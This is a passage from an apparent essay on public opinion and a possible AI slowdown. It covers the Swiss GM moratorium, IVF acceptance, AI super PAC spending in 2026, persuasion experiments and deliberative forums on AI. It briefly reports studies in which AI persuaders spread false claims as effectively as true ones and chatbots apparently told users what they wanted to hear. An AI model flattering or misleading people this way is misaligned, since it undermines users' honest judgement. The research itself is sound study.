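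Neither reason depended on the crops being dangerous. Research on environmental risk doesn't show that a country is wrong to prefer selling GM-free cheese. But parliament has not made that preference a permanent policy. When the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, proposed the extension to 2025, it said there was still no political consensus on ending the moratorium.

The latest extension also came about because the government was late in producing a law on new breeding techniques that parliament had requested. A parliamentary committee proposed two more years to avoid a gap in the law, and the government asked for five, which annoyed the business federation economiesuisse (*Gentech-Moratorium*). The lower house approved five years by 153 votes to 42 (Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025)). The draft law would cautiously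 admit some plants made with the new techniques. Lawyers argue in the University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* that the moratorium itself also needs rethinking, because scientists are increasingly sure that GM plants are no riskier than conventionally bred ones.

Extending Switzerland's moratorium on commercial GM crops has been easy partly because it restricts little. It allows field trials and the sale of imported GM food, and most Swiss people never notice it. A moratorium on frontier AI would have powerful opponents from the first day, so it would be more likely to end early. The Swiss case still shows that an expiry date does not force a legislature to decide, since it can always set a later one.

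### Why people accepted in vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, frightened many people before it worked. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought "test-tube babies" were against God's will. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the scientists who later succeeded. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. The next month Gallup found 60 per cent of Americans in favour of IVF and 28 per cent against.

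Acceptance of IVF lasted, and in 2024, 82 per cent of Americans told Gallup that it was morally acceptable. They were much more divided about destroying spare embryos, which 49 per cent considered acceptable and 43 per cent wrong. Legislators took far longer to settle the law on embryo research than the public took to accept babies conceived through IVF.

The birth of one healthy child probably changed more minds than the nine years of debate between the two polls. The treatment had an obvious benefit for couples whom most people sympathised with. Anyone who disapproved could decline it, and a failure would have harmed one family, not a whole population. Early GM crops, by contrast, mainly helped farmers and seed companies, while shoppers were asked to accept a possible risk for little visible gain.

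Gaskell's surveys support this explanation. In the 1990s most Europeans approved of genetic engineering to make medicines or to test for inherited diseases, but they were much less supportive of GM food. They accepted some risk when they thought an application was useful, but they opposed even useful applications if they had moral objections to them.

Many AI products resemble IVF in these respects, because people can see what a chatbot does for them and can choose not to use it. Superintelligence would be different because nobody could opt out of it, and there may be no small success, like the birth of one healthy baby, to show that the larger project is safe.

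### What knowledge does to attitudes

Scientists have often assumed that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, a meta-analysis of 193 national surveys in 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts were slightly more positive about science. The link was weak everywhere and similar across countries, but it varied a good deal between topics. Even a correlation of 0.1 would mean knowledge accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

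Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) asked Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. The same pattern appeared in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change, where party loyalty may matter more. The study compares people at a single moment, so it does not show that ignorance causes opposition.

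In Bisconti's survey, feeling informed was instead associated with support. Of the people who felt very well informed about nuclear energy, 75 per cent strongly favoured it and 4 per cent strongly opposed it. Feeling well informed can therefore accompany strong support for one technology and strong opposition to another.

Experiments give better evidence that information changes minds. In 2025 Bisconti showed people a graph comparing how much of the time different kinds of power plant run at full output. The share who strongly favoured nuclear energy rose from 29 to 44 per cent. In 2026 Bisconti tested eight favourable statements, and the share rose only from 30 to 33 per cent. Bisconti tested only information that favoured nuclear power and measured opinion again within the same survey, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

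Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students the science behind GM food over five weeks, and the students became more positive about it and more willing to eat it. Several weeks of teaching can therefore bring opinion closer to that of scientists, at least among students who agree to attend. The people Fernbach studied are harder to reach, because they think they already understand GM food and so have little reason to take a course on it.

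## Campaign money, party loyalty and AI persuasion during a slowdown

McPhetres and colleagues taught students about GM food for five weeks, and the teachers were not trying to win an election. During a slowdown, most people would instead learn about AI from party leaders, campaign advertisements and the AI companies' own chatbots. Extra time for citizens to think would also give people with a stake in the decision more time to organise.

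### How party leaders' views reach voters

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that a message changes a person's mind only if she hears it and accepts it. People who follow politics closely hear almost everything but recognise and reject arguments from the other side, while people who ignore politics might accept almost anything but hear very little.

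Suppose the most attentive people have a 90 per cent chance of hearing the other party's message and a 10 per cent chance of then accepting it, while the least attentive have a 10 per cent chance of hearing it and a 90 per cent chance of then accepting it. In each group, 9 per cent will change their minds. If everyone else has a 50 per cent chance of hearing the message and a 50 per cent chance of then accepting it, 25 per cent of them will change their minds.

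People have less reason to reject messages from their own party, so its most attentive supporters adopt its view first and the rest follow as they hear it. Attentive Democrats and Republicans move in the same direction when the leaders of both parties agree, and move apart when the leaders divide. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. While most leaders of both parties backed the war, attentive Americans were the most likely to support it, whatever their politics. After the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against it, while attentive conservatives mostly did not.

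A voter with a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing where her party stands on AI has a 47 per cent chance of noticing within six months and a 92 per cent chance within two years. A two-year slowdown could therefore give nearly everyone time to learn their party's position, including people who learned nothing else about AI. Swedish voters moved towards their parties' positions on nuclear power once the parties had taken sides.

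Politicians sometimes follow voters instead, as the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania seem to have done on data centers before the midterms.

### Whether AI is acquiring party sides

AI is partly a partisan issue in the United States. Democrats have become more worried about it than Republicans and much more supportive of regulation. Pigman (2026) reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, called Anthropic "left-wing" and accused it of using fear to win rules that would suit it.

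Some of the largest donors have also taken sides, giving mostly to Republicans. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $50 million. Many Democrats ran against the technology companies, and after the party won the House, Representative Casar said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

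But Republican leaders disagree with one another. Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a clause in a budget package to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress removed it after members of both parties objected, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to sue states whose AI rules it considered excessive, while Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, backed a state "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI". In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned partly on his defiance and won a seat in the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

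On Zaller's account, a Republican who follows politics closely hears her own side argue both for and against regulation. If Democrats in Congress passed a slowdown and Trump vetoed it, her side's message would be much clearer. A party-line vote for a slowdown might therefore harden opinion before people had learned much, whereas a bill with sponsors from both parties would give voters no simple party line to follow.

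### Who paid in the 2026 elections

Most of the money spent on AI policy in the campaign came through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table's spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

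| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Race of Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 backed | 10 of 17 backed |

Other counts are lower. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, citing Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. White's page on the larger pro-industry network, *Leading the Future* (Citation Needed), lists $37.3 million in spending on federal candidates. The higher figures probably include state races and work by affiliated non-profits, which do not have to name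 their donors.

Each network supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats, according to White's figures. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, Public First had spent about three-quarters of its money supporting Democrats by July, but most of that went to Bores.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic funded its side of the contest mainly through a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be used for elections. Money given for lobbying or issue campaigns can still free up other donations for elections. Critics also suspect that the rules Anthropic favours would benefit its business. NDTV Profit describes both networks as keen promoters of AI, so they disagreed over how to regulate the industry, and neither proposed stopping it.

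Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary citizens and that companies tend to get the policies they pay for.

### What the money bought

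The win counts are weak evidence of whether the spending worked, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Sledge calculated before the election that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The primary for New York's 12th congressional district was the biggest test. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future ran advertisements against him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The result also does not show that the larger budget wins, because Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

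In the South Carolina Senate race, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a target. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Other big spenders, including the crypto industry, also lost, so nobody can separate the effect of the AI money from the general swing.

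Some politicians Leading the Future supported turned out to disagree with it. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

The network copied its strategy from the crypto industry, which spent heavily against a few sceptical candidates in 2024. Election results can't show whether the network's spending frightened other legislators, because they don't record who quietly dropped an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress are now more afraid of voters than of the AI industry's money.

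The campaigns did little to teach voters about AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements that might not mention AI, on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity. One advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the American immigration authorities. A voter could have seen it many times without learning that investors in AI companies had paid for it or that AI regulation was the reason.

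Money is also more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block regulation. This helps the companies while the law allows developers to continue. If Congress passed a moratorium with no end date, the companies would need 60 votes to lift it. If the moratorium expired on a fixed date, they would regain the advantage, because they would only have to block its renewal. A short slowdown with a stated end is the easiest kind to defend when nobody has authorized it, but lobbyists would know exactly when to spend. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

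### How persuasive chatbots are

Campaigners could also use AI to persuade people during a slowdown. A 2023 meta-analysis found that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. In 2025, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg published experiments in the journal *Science* in which 19 models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

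*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Participants were not told whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

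The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved people beyond the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

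The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses. For the second experiment they also practised against the AI that had beaten them, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been chance.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

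In the fourth experiment, AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among 2,782 people questioned again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. The effect on donations had vanished. A single conversation early in a two-year slowdown would therefore matter little by the end of it, but a wave of conversations in the week before a referendum could matter a great deal. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were also paid to chat, and campaigners may struggle to get people to talk for 14 minutes.

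### Chatbots as advisers

People also ask chatbots about politics when no one is trying to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether such conversations change minds in the same direction as deliberation does. It used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, which covered chatbot behaviour, voting, energy, tax and benefits. Of 4,088 Americans recruited online, three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with one of six models, each from a different company, and the rest chatted about travel.

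For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change of opinion after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support when people deliberated also tended to gain it after the conversations. The travel group showed no such pattern, so chatbot use alone does not explain it.

Deliberation brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on these proposals, but talking with the chatbots did not. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. If so, chatbots would do little to slow the sorting by party that Zaller describes.

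The study supports the modest conclusion that popular chatbots in ordinary use shift opinion on familiar American policy questions in roughly the same way deliberation does. It measured opinions only just before and after a conversation, so it cannot show whether people had carefully considered their new views. It did not cover the pace of AI development, and the models were not instructed to persuade anyone.

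An adviser that takes so little time to consult would weaken the case for rational ignorance. Twenty hours of study was not worthwhile for the voter in the earlier example, whose vote was worth $500 to the country. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot would take only $5 worth of her time, so it would be worthwhile if it had even a one-in-a-hundred chance of correcting her vote. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves did. That is encouraging, but it also means chatbots mainly help people curious enough to ask.

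### Who would control the advisers

A slowdown would restrict the companies that supply these advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will generate arguments for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, but they would usually rent it from the same companies.

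A biased chatbot might never say anything false. It could describe the medical benefits of faster development in detail and the case for waiting in one sentence. Users would have trouble noticing, and switching to another chatbot might not help. Hewitt and colleagues found that all six models shifted opinions in much the same way, so comparing them would not reveal a bias they shared.

Independent researchers could look for such a bias with the method used in *DeliberationBench*. They would need a deliberative poll on whether to slow AI, and would compare its results with each chatbot's effect on people's answers to the same questions. Hewitt and colleagues say that gaps that benefit the model's maker deserve particular concern. Researchers would have to repeat the test throughout a slowdown, because a company can quickly change its model's instructions and people's views of AI may change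 as the technology does.

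## What happens when citizens deliberate about AI

Nobody seems to have held a deliberative poll on whether to slow AI. But since 2023, governments, universities and companies have gathered nearly 4,000 people to deliberate about other aspects of AI. Where organisers reported how participants' general view of AI changed, it became more favourable. This is a problem for campaigners who expect an informed public to demand a slowdown.

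### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). In October 2023 Meta held one about AI chatbots with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

1. First survey. The polling company YouGov questioned about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to take part in a discussion.
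2. Control group. Of the 5,476 who were interested, 3,974 received an invitation. The other 1,502 formed a control group, which would only answer the surveys.
3. Briefing. Participants received 38 proposals with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had checked the material.
4. Small groups. People discussed the proposals by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted those who had said nothing and stepped in when someone was rude.
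5. Questions to experts. Each group agreed on questions, which panels of experts with opposing views answered in front of all the groups.
6. Second survey. After the weekend, participants and the control group answered the same questions again.

In the end, 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 completed the control surveys. The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without deliberation. If support for a proposal rose from 50 to 60 per cent among participants and from 50 to 53 per cent in the control group, researchers would attribute seven of the ten points to deliberation. The other three could be due to the news or to answering the question twice.

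In the strictest version, the pollster starts with a random sample of the population. YouGov instead draws on people who have signed up to answer surveys, then weights the results to match the population by age, sex and education.

### How a citizens' assembly differs

Unlike deliberative polls, which produce percentages, citizens' assemblies produce a text. They are usually much smaller and have no control group, but their members have more say over what they discuss.

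The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland that the center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

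The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI and questioned two members of parliament. On the second, they heard from more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups, and on the third they cut these to five. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted where they had to choose between them, and edited the final wording together.

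Members of an assembly can raise an issue that the organisers never thought of, which people answering a fixed questionnaire cannot do. But without a control group, nobody can tell which of the members' views they would have reached by reading the news at home.

### Deliberative polls on AI

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum became more positive about AI in all four countries. The table shows the percentage who said AI has a positive impact.

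| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |

These figures cover only the participants, so any change in the control group still has to be subtracted from them. The rises are small enough for this to matter, except in Spain. The American rise amounts to about 18 of 393 participants.

Some participants may have changed their minds because they tried a chatbot. The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent between the two surveys. Many of the new users were probably curious about what they were going to discuss, or had just discussed.

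After deliberating, citizens were more critical of chatbots in some ways and less critical in others. The share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data grew by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but fewer people in every country believed that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically.

Another deliberative poll, which Stanford's center for research on democracy (CDDRL) lists among its work, covered AI in government decisions about refugees, welfare and parole. It also had a control group, and participants became more supportive of using AI as they learned about the cases. Because these decisions are much more serious than how chatbots should behave, this poll is a better sign that the pattern is general. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, treat it as established that deliberative polls can make people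 more optimistic about AI, but say it is unclear whether this varies by age, education and income.

Meta continued the series in October 2024, when about 900 people in five countries discussed AI agents, with about 1,000 in a control group, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Participants considered how agents should interact with people and how they should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" (Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025)). Stanford CDDRL's *AI Wearables* reports that 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed privacy and wearable devices that use AI in two later forums.

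In November 2025 Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in a forum of 503 people in India and the United States (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026)). The companies asked participants how people should use agents and where they saw the most value. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred low-risk uses and were open to riskier ones with safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* similarly concludes from the earlier forums that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

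In October 2025, Stanford's lab held a national poll on a question closer to legislation. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI act, with control groups of 273 and 67. The act concerned algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing, not chatbots. Colorado's legislature narrowed the law the following year and dropped the requirement for impact assessments, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

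The lab's summary does not show which way opinion moved, and the group sizes limit what the poll could detect. On a yes-or-no question that divided people evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points between the national participants and their control group, and up to 18 points in Colorado. The poll could not detect shifts as small as those in Meta's forum unless the researchers compared each person's two answers.

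### Assemblies in Belgium, Switzerland and Ireland

The largest shift came from Belgium. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government chose 60 citizens by lot to meet over three weekends and advise on how AI should develop in the EU. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* gives their average agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

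| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The panel had no control group, and its report warns that the figures apply only to the participants. The last row suggests that they were not a typical group even at the start, since an average of 4.9 means that at least about 85 per cent of them gave the top score before the first session.

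Their private answers also fit badly with what they wrote together. After three weekends, hardly anyone agreed that AI threatened employment. Yet almost all of them approved a text that warns of rising unemployment, lost pay and a threat to many professions, and suggests a tax on robots. Perhaps members thought governments could prevent these harms by acting in time. An average score cannot show that condition, so the text is probably the better guide to what they wanted.

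Members of the Belgian panel were struck by the gap between what citizens know about AI and how fast companies introduce it, which supports one part of the argument for a slowdown. They called for a large public effort to close this gap. The panel itself did little to close it, because few journalists attended.

Members of the Swiss assembly also reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant among the 39 of 40 members who completed the questionnaire at the end. The assembly's 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose products permanently destroy jobs, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to check that companies behave ethically.

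In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in health care. They called it "a defining opportunity for Ireland" in a letter to two ministers, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. Their 25 recommendations included a regulator with the power to license AI and punish breaches, a commissioner to handle complaints, and plans for what hospitals should do if a system fails. The recommendations don't show how far the jurors' views changed over the four months.

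In all three countries, people who liked AI also wanted the state to control it more closely. Learning about AI did not turn them against regulation, even where it made them less worried.

### Questions that nobody put to them

No organiser appears to have asked these groups whether to pause AI development, whether to permit superintelligence, or how seriously to take the risk of extinction. The titles in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its work, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, cover chatbots, agents and, in Taiwan, the reliability of information. Meta asked how a chatbot should behave, which assumes that companies will build it.

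Greater optimism after these discussions is therefore weak evidence about whether people want a slowdown. A person can come to like chatbots and still want companies to delay superintelligence, just as the small groups in Britain's GM debate came to see more benefits but also worried more. These deliberations don't support campaigners for a slowdown either. If learning about AI reliably made people more alarmed about its general direction, some of that alarm should have appeared in Belgium or Switzerland, where members could write what they liked.

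The Swiss case comes closest to a test. In the survey beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 40 members then chose five issues themselves, and loss of control was not among them. They may have found the danger less pressing once they knew more, or their programme may have given them little reason to discuss it. The opening lecture covered how AI works, what resources it needs and what Swiss developers are doing, while the politicians spoke about topics including data security and regulation.

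Members called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. They also wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They asked politicians to move faster in response, but did not ask developers to slow down. Nobody seems to have offered them that option, so their silence on it is weak evidence of how they would have voted.

### Whether the changes last

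None of the AI groups has a published follow-up long enough to show whether members kept their new views. The best evidence comes from "America in One Room", a September 2019 event in Dallas. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 523 registered voters, whom NORC recruited from a random sample, spent a long weekend discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys.

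Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals at the start. The parties moved closer together on 20 of these, and on a few proposals one party moved by as much as 40 percentage points. The control group hardly changed.

The researchers combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and asked the questions again ten months later.

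| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

On immigration, where views had changed most, less than a third of the change remained. Health care was the exception, but the change there had been small. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

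Most of the change in opinion had gone ten months later. People had returned to their usual friends and news, memories had faded, and a presidential campaign had begun. Fishkin and colleagues do not think this undermines the method. They argue that a government seeking advice should care about the judgement people reached while the arguments were fresh. This is a reasonable defence of deliberative polls as advice, but it is less help to someone who hopes that a slowdown will let opinion settle. If a legislature wanted to act on a deliberative poll about AI, it would do better to hold the poll shortly before its decision than in the first month of a two-year pause.

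The weekend affected how people took part in politics. Just before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Participants were slightly more liberal before the weekend, which may explain some of the gap. To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to predict how people with given views and backgrounds would vote. Participants in the middle of the policy scale were still much more likely to choose Biden than predicted.

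Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a civic awakening. Ten months later, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing, and knew more about politics. Their knowledge had not risen by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned more afterwards. A group that deliberated about AI might similarly lose its opinions on particular rules but keep reading about the subject, which would be useful during a slowdown.

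A later event tested whether the method works without human moderators. In *America in One Room: Climate and Energy*, held in 2021, 962 Americans met online in 104 small groups, with another 661 people in a control group. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The researchers surveyed both groups again a year later, close to the midterm elections, mainly to see whether deliberation had led people to vote in line with their policy views. If software can run the discussions, a government could afford to repeat them as AI changes, which might make up for the fading of its effects.

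### How opinions change in the discussions

An average rating can rise because everyone moves a little in the same direction or because some people change sides. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by checking whether participants changed places with one another. Suppose Anna rates a proposal 8 out of 10 and Ben rates it 4. They change places if Anna falls to 5 and Ben rises to 7, but not if both move towards the middle and Anna stays ahead. Goyal and colleagues call changing places opinion mixing, and think it is a sign that people reconsidered the question instead of drifting towards the average.

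Kendall's tau measures how well people's answers keep their order by comparing every possible pair of people. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs swap as stay the same. In Meta's 2023 forum, the typical figure was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, and it was lower for participants on 41 of the 44 questions. In an earlier and much larger Meta forum on virtual worlds, held in 32 countries, it was lower for participants on 69 of 71 questions.

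The difference is consistent but small. The control group, whose members had discussed nothing, had a tau of 0.385, which means that about 69 pairs in 100 kept their order. The group that deliberated had a tau of 0.327, which means that about 66 did. Deliberation therefore added roughly three swapped pairs in 100 to the 31 or so that swapped without it, so most of the reshuffling is the ordinary inconsistency that Converse noticed in the 1950s.

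Deliberation helped people form an opinion. In the 2023 forum, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent among participants but stayed at about 8 per cent in the control group.

Deliberation did not always bring agreement. In the virtual-worlds forum, participants' views became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with 2 in the control group. On the other questions, their views moved closer together. A deliberation on slowing AI could therefore leave people further apart, though with better reasons for disagreeing.

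To find out what persuades people, Goyal and colleagues also studied transcripts of a 2021 event at American colleges, where 617 people discussed climate and political reform. They used AI models to rate 6,232 statements. Groups whose members spoke in favour of a proposal moved towards it, and the link was stronger when speakers backed up their points. Whether a statement contained a new idea made no detectable difference.

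Goyal and colleagues conclude that good reasoning matters more than new information. But they rated justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a touching story about a chatbot would score well and a careful abstract argument might not. This matters for debates about superintelligence, since nobody has experienced it. The results are also correlational, so people who already leaned towards a proposal may have been the ones who spoke up for it.

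### Who turns up

People who agree to spend a weekend discussing AI may like it more than the general public does. Of those YouGov invited to Meta's 2023 forum, 39 per cent came. In Switzerland, 177 of the 7,000 people who received a letter volunteered, or about 2.5 per cent.

The Meta participants look unusual. Nearly 60 per cent of the American participants had already used a chatbot when the forum began, whereas Pew found the following year that 33 per cent of American adults used one. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Weighting by age and education does not correct for a greater interest in technology.

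Chang and colleagues partly address the concern about selection by reporting that chatbot users and non-users in the forum generally had similar views, moved in the same direction and ended up closer together. Selection also matters less for measuring change, because the control group came from the same pool of volunteers. The comparison is still imperfect because 74 per cent of the control group finished, compared with 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate. Answering a second survey takes much less effort than attending a weekend of deliberation, so the people who deliberated were probably keener than the controls.

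Assemblies can correct for some kinds of bias in who volunteers. In the Swiss survey, 44 per cent of respondents had a degree, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers. The lottery reduced the share to 38 per cent in the final group. The organisers knew the volunteers' views on AI from the questionnaire, but balanced the group by political views instead. An assembly on slowing AI could easily use volunteers' views on AI in its lottery.

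### Who sets the questions and pays

Organisers influence the result by choosing the questions, the experts and the order of events. On their first day, Belgian panellists were welcomed by the foreign minister, whose government regarded AI as a way to make the EU more competitive, and then watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI. In Switzerland, a professor from the centre that organised the assembly gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. The members' proposals include permanent funding for AI research and give the professor's university as one example.

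Neither case shows bad faith. Swiss members rated the university's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and politicians from two parties also spoke to them. But people new to a subject cannot easily notice what an introduction leaves out. A critic of the industry would have planned a different first morning, and participants' attitudes might then have changed differently.

The same doubt is stronger when a company pays for the forum. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta said it wanted public feedback to add to the advice of experts and others. Democracy Technologies notes that governments and civil society groups usually run such events. Soon after the findings came out, the advertising trade publication MediaPost suggested in *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready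 For People* that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about AI through advertising campaigns.

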